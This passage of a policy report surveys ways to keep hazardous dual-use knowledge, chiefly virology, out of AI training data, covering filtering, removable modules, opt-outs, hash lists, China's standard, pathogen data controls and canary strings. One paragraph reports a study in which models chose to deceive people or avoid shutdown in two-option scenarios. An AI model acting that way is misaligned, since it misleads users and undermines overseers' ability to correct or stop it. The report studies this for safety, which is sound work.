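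A third approach confines hazardous knowledge to parts of the model that the developer can delete. Roland and colleagues, working with Anthropic, added a small module to a model for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text mainly changes the virology module. Deleting that module removed the model's virology ability about as well as filtering did, and was about as hard for an attacker to reverse. The developer can also keep the module for a vetted laboratory. Because each module can be kept or deleted separately, one training run with four modules yields 16 possible versions of the model. Modules did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels, which is closer to the state of a real web corpus. However, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an earlier study of the same idea, found that some variants gave a worse balance between lost and retained knowledge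 than filtering did.

| Method | What happens to hazardous text in training | What someone with the weights has to do | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | The developer drops the whole document | Train the knowledge in | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Token filtering | The developer blanks or masks the hazardous words | Train the knowledge in | 1.8 billion |
| Removable modules | The model learns it mostly in a separate module | Train the knowledge in, if the developer deleted the module first | 5 billion |
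| Token Inoculation | The model learns it under a marker | Undo the refusals | 14 billion |

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering a "blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. Anthropic has not used the paper's modules in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Can hazardous science be separated from useful science?

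The most serious objection to both filters and modules is that much hazardous knowledge is dual-use. A researcher developing a vaccine and someone trying to cause an outbreak need much of the same virology. A model trained without text that is plainly about weapons can still learn most of the underlying science elsewhere, but removing that science too makes the model less useful to doctors and biologists. Anthropic accepts that some abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

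The experiments don't settle how serious this is. O'Brien and colleagues maintained the amount of harmless biology text by replacing some of the removed documents with others their classifier had approved. But multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model has become worse at helping with real research. Losing a lot of scientific text probably does a model some harm, as Fan and colleagues' results with medical sites suggest.

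Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete version by training the filtered model further on the removed text, which would cost much less than training a second model from scratch. Someone would have to decide who counts as trusted. A scientist at a small university might find it harder to qualify than one at a large company, even if both did equally harmless work.

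### Filtering for behaviour

Experts agree more on the promise of filtering training data than on its limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad evidence review by researchers from many countries, calls filtering effective against some undesired abilities and promising for models with published weights. It also says that scientists don't yet fully understand how training data produces particular abilities, and that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

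Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, filtered harmful and toxic text from a model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues say the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones after both had safety training. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a bad request.

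Text about misbehaving AI also seems to affect how models behave, but removing it helps less than adding text about well-behaved AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of writing about AI, then gave them scenarios with one acceptable choice and one harmful choice, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text made the harmful choice 45 per cent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31 per cent, while adding invented stories and articles about badly behaved AI raised it to 51 per cent. Adding examples of well-behaved AI, with nothing removed, reduced it to 9 per cent. After later safety training, when instructed to behave well, this model still made the harmful choice 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained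 on ordinary web text. But the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one after safety training, perhaps because the training could target a more pronounced fault. All of these figures come from two-option questions, which are a weak guide to how an AI agent would act over a long task.

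## Could scraping law and crawler blocking keep hazardous content out?

Scraping law and crawler blocking keep some hazardous content out of training data, but by accident. They give website owners, copyright owners and people named in a text some control over what is collected, and most of them want to protect their income, servers or privacy. A developer that wants to exclude hazardous content can probably do much better with a filter, which lets it decide what a model learns.

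### Who would have to act?

Suppose a laboratory publishes a paper on a virus, and one of the methods in the paper would help someone cause an outbreak. The paper is lawful, and other scientists use it. Copies are on the journal's website and in the university's repository, and a review article explains the method in different words.

| Tool | Who has to use it | Likely reason to use it | What it covers |
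|---|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt and other opt-outs | The owner of each site with a copy | Licence income, dislike of AI training | Pages on that site |
| Technical blocks | The site owner or its network company | Server load, lost visitors | Pages on that site |
| Terms of service and computer-access law | The site owner, in court | Licence income, server costs | The visit or the broken promise |
| Copyright | The copyright owner, often the publisher | Payment | The wording, but not the facts or the method |
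| Privacy law | A regulator or a person named in the text | Privacy | Personal data |
| Filtering | The developer | Safety, reputation | Any text the filter recognises |

The journal and the university want people to read the paper, so neither is likely to block crawlers because of the method it describes. The journal might block them from all its papers to sell licences, but a developer that bought a licence would receive the dangerous paper with the rest.

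Even a publisher that wanted to suppress the method couldn't use copyright to do so. The US Copyright Act doesn't protect procedures, processes or methods of operation, so the publisher has no claim over a review article that explains the method in its own words, or over a model that learns it from that article. Papers that US federal employees write as part of their jobs have no US copyright. Privacy law doesn't help unless the paper identifies someone.

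Site owners and network companies also choose which pages to block for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the content is. Cloudflare's new default blocks training crawlers on pages with adverts, which a university repository probably doesn't have. The university could list a hazardous paper in robots.txt, but that file is public, so the rule would draw attention to the page. People who publish dangerous material on purpose have little reason to refuse crawlers, and misinformation sites rarely refuse them in robots.txt.

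The law is more useful once the holder of dangerous material has decided to restrict it. If a laboratory keeps its data behind a login, an outsider who gets in after being warned to stay out risks a claim under the CFAA, the US anti-hacking statute. The US ban on circumventing access controls would add less, because it covers only copyrighted works, and raw measurements are facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

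### A worked example

An opt-out keeps a hazardous document out of a corpus only if the site refuses crawlers, the crawler complies, and no other copy is open to crawlers. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose half of all hazardous documents are on sites that opt out, crawlers comply 90 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent of those documents have no other copy open to crawlers. Opt-outs then keep out 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 13.5 per cent of the hazardous documents.

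| Assumption | On sites that opt out | Crawling that obeys | No copy elsewhere | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 90% | 30% | 13.5% |
| Few sites opt out | 7% | 90% | 30% | 1.9% |
| All crawlers obey | 50% | 100% | 30% | 15% |
| Most sites opt out | 90% | 90% | 30% | 24.3% |
| Few documents have copies | 50% | 90% | 80% | 36% |
| All three are high | 90% | 95% | 80% | 68.4% |

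The 7 per cent in the second row is the top of the range that Longpre and colleagues gave for the restricted share of three whole corpora in April 2024. The share may be different for hazardous documents, especially if many of them are in scientific journals that refuse crawlers.

Better compliance by crawlers hardly changes the result, because most crawling in the example already complies, so copies matter more. When Fan and colleagues removed sites that refused crawlers, most documents with New York Times passages remained, so 30 per cent isn't an unreasonably low guess for the share without copies. The inputs also affect each other. If more sites opted out, fewer open copies would remain, and the share without copies would rise.

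The 13.5 per cent is an average across developers. A developer that obeys every refusal loses 15 per cent of the hazardous documents, along with every harmless page on the same sites. One that ignores all refusals loses none of these.

A developer's filter works on all the text it has collected, including copies. If the filter catches 80 per cent of hazardous documents (its recall), which is also an assumption, it would remove about six times as many as opt-outs do in the starting case. Using the filter and opt-outs together would leave 17.3 per cent of the hazardous documents, compared with 20 per cent for the filter alone, provided the filter does equally well on documents from both kinds of site.

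Real recall is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of hazardous documents to test against. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists high recall as a research goal, along with precision, efficiency and coverage of the web's many languages.

Removing most documents may not remove the knowledge in them. Suppose ten documents explain the same method and a filter misses each one independently. With 80 per cent recall, the filter would catch all ten only about 11 per cent of the time, and with 99 per cent recall, about 90 per cent of the time. If opt-outs had a 13.5 per cent chance of removing each document, they would almost never remove all ten. A model might not learn the method from one surviving document, but the example suggests that a safety measure needs very high recall. Even then, a model that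 can search the web may find the method there.

### What can lists of known images teach?

Developers already exclude images of child sexual abuse because of their content. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from files. A program can recognise a known image by comparing its hash with the list, without anyone having to look at it.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported links to such images in LAION-5B, the dataset in the Kneschke lawsuit. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* puts the number of suspected instances at more than 3,000. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version eight months later. LAION (2024) describes in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* how it compared three sets of hashes with those it had computed for the dataset in 2023:

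| Source of the hashes | Hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |

Some of the matches overlapped, and LAION removed 2,236 links in all, many of them probably dead. The shortest list produced the most matches, presumably because Thiel had compiled it while studying this dataset. People compiling a list of hazardous text might likewise need to search the training corpora instead of relying on material experts already know about.

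LAION had filtered the dataset before its first release, but the filters missed these links. It concluded that filters alone weren't reliable enough and recommended adding expert hash lists. LAION could only urge people who had downloaded the old version to delete or update it.

Large developers also scan their own training data. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes scans by Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. In 2025, Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of items of suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, and removed them before training. So developers will screen huge amounts of data when the content is illegal and they have no use for it.

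Amazon's reports were much less useful to investigators because Amazon gave almost no information about where the files came from. NCMEC said it could do nothing with the reports. Amazon had also set its scanner to match too much rather than too little, which produced what it called "a high percentage of false positives".

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. All of Amazon's reports were matches, many of them false, between its training data and known images of real victims, but for months journalists and politicians took the total as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images. NCMEC learned about the false matches only days before the public did. If a developer reported removing a million hazardous documents, outsiders would have the same problem interpreting that figure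 unless the developer also disclosed its error rate and sources.

The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting such images in training datasets. Senator Cornyn, who sponsors the bill, says developers who followed the framework would get limited protection from liability. That could help developers who hesitate to search for material that is illegal to possess.

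Hash lists suit images better than text. An exact hash changes when someone edits a single character, and even looser matching won't catch a translation or a new explanation of the same method. Abuse images are also illegal to publish, whereas a dangerous virology paper may be lawful and useful, so whoever compiled a list of hazardous text would have to make many more contested decisions.

### China's rules for training data

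China has set numerical limits on harmful content in training data. State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, applies to generative AI services for the public. It sets out these steps:

1. **Test the source.** Before collecting data, the developer checks a random sample from the source, which may be a website, a supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer must not collect from it.
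2. **Test the data.** After collection, the developer samples the data again and rejects the source if it exceeds the same limit.
3. **Filter the rest.** The developer filters all remaining data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.

For assessments, the standard suggests checking at least 4,000 items of each type by hand, and 96 per cent of them must pass. In an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, 98 per cent must pass.

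These limits are too loose to catch rare hazards. A scientific archive in which one paper in a thousand was dangerous would fall well under the 5 per cent limit. If one document in 100,000 explained how to make a weapon, a random check of 4,000 documents would have only about a 4 per cent chance of including one. Even if it did, the corpus would pass, because up to 4 per cent of the sample may fail.

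The standard also forbids developers from collecting data that others have expressly placed off limits, for example through robots.txt. On paper, this is a clearer duty than any in US law. Developers must keep collection records, and the suggested assessment samples at least 1,000 items to check that their time and source were recorded, then checks 100 of those for forbidden data. An assessor could therefore detect widespread disregard of robots.txt, but would probably miss a few pages taken from one newspaper.

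The standard may not be strictly enforced. It is formally a recommendation, though it is meant to support the filing and registration of AI services. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely. Bytespider, a crawler run by China's ByteDance, ignored robots.txt in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which began before the standard took effect.

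The standard mostly covers other kinds of harm. It lists 31 risks, 29 of which count towards the 5 per cent limit. The list begins with incitement to subvert state power and includes separatism, terrorism, pornography, discrimination and violations of commercial and personal rights. No item mentions knowledge of biological or chemical weapons, although a regulator could perhaps fit it under endangering national security.

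### Restricting biological data before it reaches the web

The methods discussed so far all deal with material that is already online. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the most dangerous new biological data off the open web. Their main concern is models trained on genetic sequences and laboratory measurements rather than ordinary text.

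Their scheme has five levels. The lowest covers most biological data and has no restrictions. At the second, access is managed, and the data's holder logs who uses it. The third requires proof of identity, and the fourth requires approval for each use. The top level covers data on changes that make potentially pandemic viruses more dangerous, and it requires screening before access. At the two highest levels, scientists would bring their programs to a secure computing system, called a trusted research environment, and could take out only results that had passed a check. Crawlers therefore could not copy the data.

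The proposal rests on early evidence that leaving data out of training can limit what a model is able to do. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. It improved at some of these tasks after other researchers fine-tuned it on human virus genomes. Because the missing data was public, excluding it from one model only delayed anyone who wanted to restore the ability. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want controls on who can obtain new data, in addition to whatever developers choose to exclude.

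Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting only newly created data, so their scheme would not cover sequences already in public databases. It also assumes that measurements of what a virus does are especially useful to a model. They acknowledge that the scheme's levels would need revision if models can work out what a virus does from sequences alone.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as publicly funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal. The deadline and right of appeal respond to complaints about existing US controls on human genetic data, under which committees can take months to decide and appeals are difficult or impossible. Secure computing is expensive, so Congress would have to fund a shared system that small laboratories could use.

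Other biosecurity researchers want to combine exclusion with controlled access. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends checking where training data came from and leaving out restricted pathogen sequences. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, proposes removing the most hazardous class of content from pretraining data. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could still get answers about the next class. But *BioTIER* notes that nobody has systematically deployed the necessary identity checks for AI biosecurity.

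Holders keep hazardous content out of training data mainly by not publishing it, which works equally well against developers who ignore robots.txt. Scraping law only supports this by penalising some of the people who break in to get the content.

### Canary strings

Authors can also mark a document to ask developers to leave it out of training data. For example, the makers of an AI test can put a canary string, a unique run of characters, in their files so that developers can find and exclude them. BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, uses one. The string works like a robots.txt rule, but it is part of the text, so it would help when other sites copy a document.

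A canary string is only a request that developers exclude the text from training. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary strings work only if developers know about them and respond. Anyone who copies the text can also delete the string.

A canary can sometimes show that a developer ignored it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, uses a 28-character canary. Its maintainers first search a model's output for the exact string, then for near matches, in case the model reproduces it imperfectly. To find near matches, they take each 28-character stretch of the output and count the edits needed to turn it into the canary. One wrong character gives a similarity of 1 − 1/28, or about 96 per cent.

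A match is good evidence that the string appeared somewhere in the model's training data, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that it didn't. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) concludes that most such checks require either access to the training data or an assumption about what models memorise. A developer can therefore easily promise to drop marked documents, but outsiders will find it hard to verify that it has done so.

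Canary strings suit test questions because the people who write the questions want to keep them away from models. Someone who writes a dangerous paper may not consider it dangerous, and someone who publishes weapons instructions on purpose won't add a marker. If responsible authors did use a standard string, anyone could search for it to find the documents that experts worry about most.

### A shared list or a shared filter?

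Developers could pool their work instead of each deciding alone what to exclude. Bengio and colleagues propose shared pretraining filters for child abuse images, bioweapon protocols and similar content. They call this an "area of mutual interest" because filters are easy to share and no developer benefits from having such content in its corpus. They don't call for a list of hazardous websites.

This reasoning holds for abuse images but only partly for biology. A developer that keeps borderline virology papers may end up with a better tool for drug research, so each developer has some reason to filter less than its rivals. Developers would probably agree more easily on a narrow filter for weapons instructions than on one that covered much of virology.

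Blocking whole websites would be a crude way to keep hazardous content out. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise to keep their crawlers away from recognised piracy sites, and excluding those sites loses little other useful material. A dangerous paper is more likely to share a website with thousands of useful ones. Excluding the whole journal would remove a lot of science from the training data, and crawlers could still collect the paper from a university repository. Filtering documents individually avoids both problems, as long as the filter detects the paper.

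Developers would also have to agree on where to apply the filter. If the makers of a public corpus such as FineWeb used it, everyone who downloaded the filtered corpus would benefit, including small developers who can't build a filter. Filtering Common Crawl could reach even more developers, but it would also affect researchers who use the archive.

### Would a list lead attackers to the hazard?

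A list of the most dangerous documents on the web would be useful to the people it is meant to hinder. Hashing the addresses wouldn't hide them well, because anyone can download Common Crawl's archive, hash every address in it and see which ones match the list. A shared classifier has a similar weakness, since an attacker could run it over the same archive and read the documents that scored highest.

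LAION partly hid the 2,236 suspected links by removing them along with about 65 million others that its filters had flagged as suspicious. People with an old copy of the dataset can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which few links caused concern. The same method would work for text, but the developer would have to discard a lot of harmless science to hide which documents were hazardous.

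Alternatively, a trusted organisation could keep the list or classifier on its own computers. Developers would send it documents and receive a yes or no for each. The organisation could limit how many documents each developer submits and watch for users who seem to be searching for hazards. But checking the billions of documents in a training corpus would take a great deal of computing power, and developers might not want to show an outsider their data.

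This objection is weaker for material that anyone can find with an ordinary search. It matters most for obscure documents whose importance only an expert would notice. Without expert help, a filter is also most likely to miss these documents.

### Could censors use the same tools?

A program that removes weapons instructions from a corpus can also remove political history. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that researchers who make AI safer are also building tools for censorship. They consider pretraining filters the most demanding of these tools, because a censor needs a large budget and control of the whole training process, but also the ones with the deepest effect on a model.

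China already uses this method. Ball and Hackemann cite a Financial Times report that Chinese companies begin by filtering out problematic information and compiling keywords that violate "core socialist values". CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), which introduces a draft of China's companion standard on training data, says the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Censorship can also affect models whose developers never meant to censor anything. Ball and Hackemann point to studies in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese because state control had shaped the text available in that language.

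One reply is that governments don't need Western safety research for this. Chinese companies were filtering for political content before most of the published experiments on hazardous biology, and a government can also ban a foreign model. Ball and Hackemann themselves discuss bans. They don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards could help criminals and terrorists.

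Their warning applies more strongly to a shared list that the law requires developers to use. A government could widen the definition of "harmful content" on grounds of national security, and every developer would then drop the same documents. Separate filters at competing companies make this harder, which is one reason Ball and Hackemann want many different models to remain available.

They also call for transparency, but this conflicts with the need to keep a list of hazards secret. If outsiders cannot read the list, they cannot tell whether someone has added a newspaper's reports on a government laboratory. The list's keepers could publish the criteria and the number of documents removed under each, and let independent auditors inspect the entries. Bloomfield and colleagues' plan for narrow written rules and a neutral appeal body would also help, but none of these measures would restrain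 a government that controls the auditors.

### Researchers and developers outside the system

Exclusion also hinders people who defend against disease, because they need much of the same knowledge as attackers. *BioTIER* warns that refusing harmless questions burdens legitimate scientists, and removing too much from the training data could have a similar effect. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing then has large public health benefits. A model can't adapt as quickly if its developer left the whole subject out of pretraining, unless vetted researchers already have a version trained on the full data.

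Developers who refuse to take part are the hardest problem. They can ignore opt-outs, canary strings and shared filters, and an attacker needs only one capable model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that models with downloadable weights are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, so a hazardous ability that the leading companies exclude may soon be available elsewhere.

Filtering by some developers can still reduce the risk, because it leaves attackers with fewer unfiltered models to choose from, and those may be weaker. Filtering is especially important for models with published weights. Countries could make filtering a condition of selling a model, much as the EU attaches copyright duties to models on its market. This wouldn't stop someone from downloading an unfiltered model from abroad.

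Of these measures, only restricting new data before publication affects developers who don't cooperate. It too depends on other countries, since a laboratory elsewhere could publish similar data openly. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore think their system will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.
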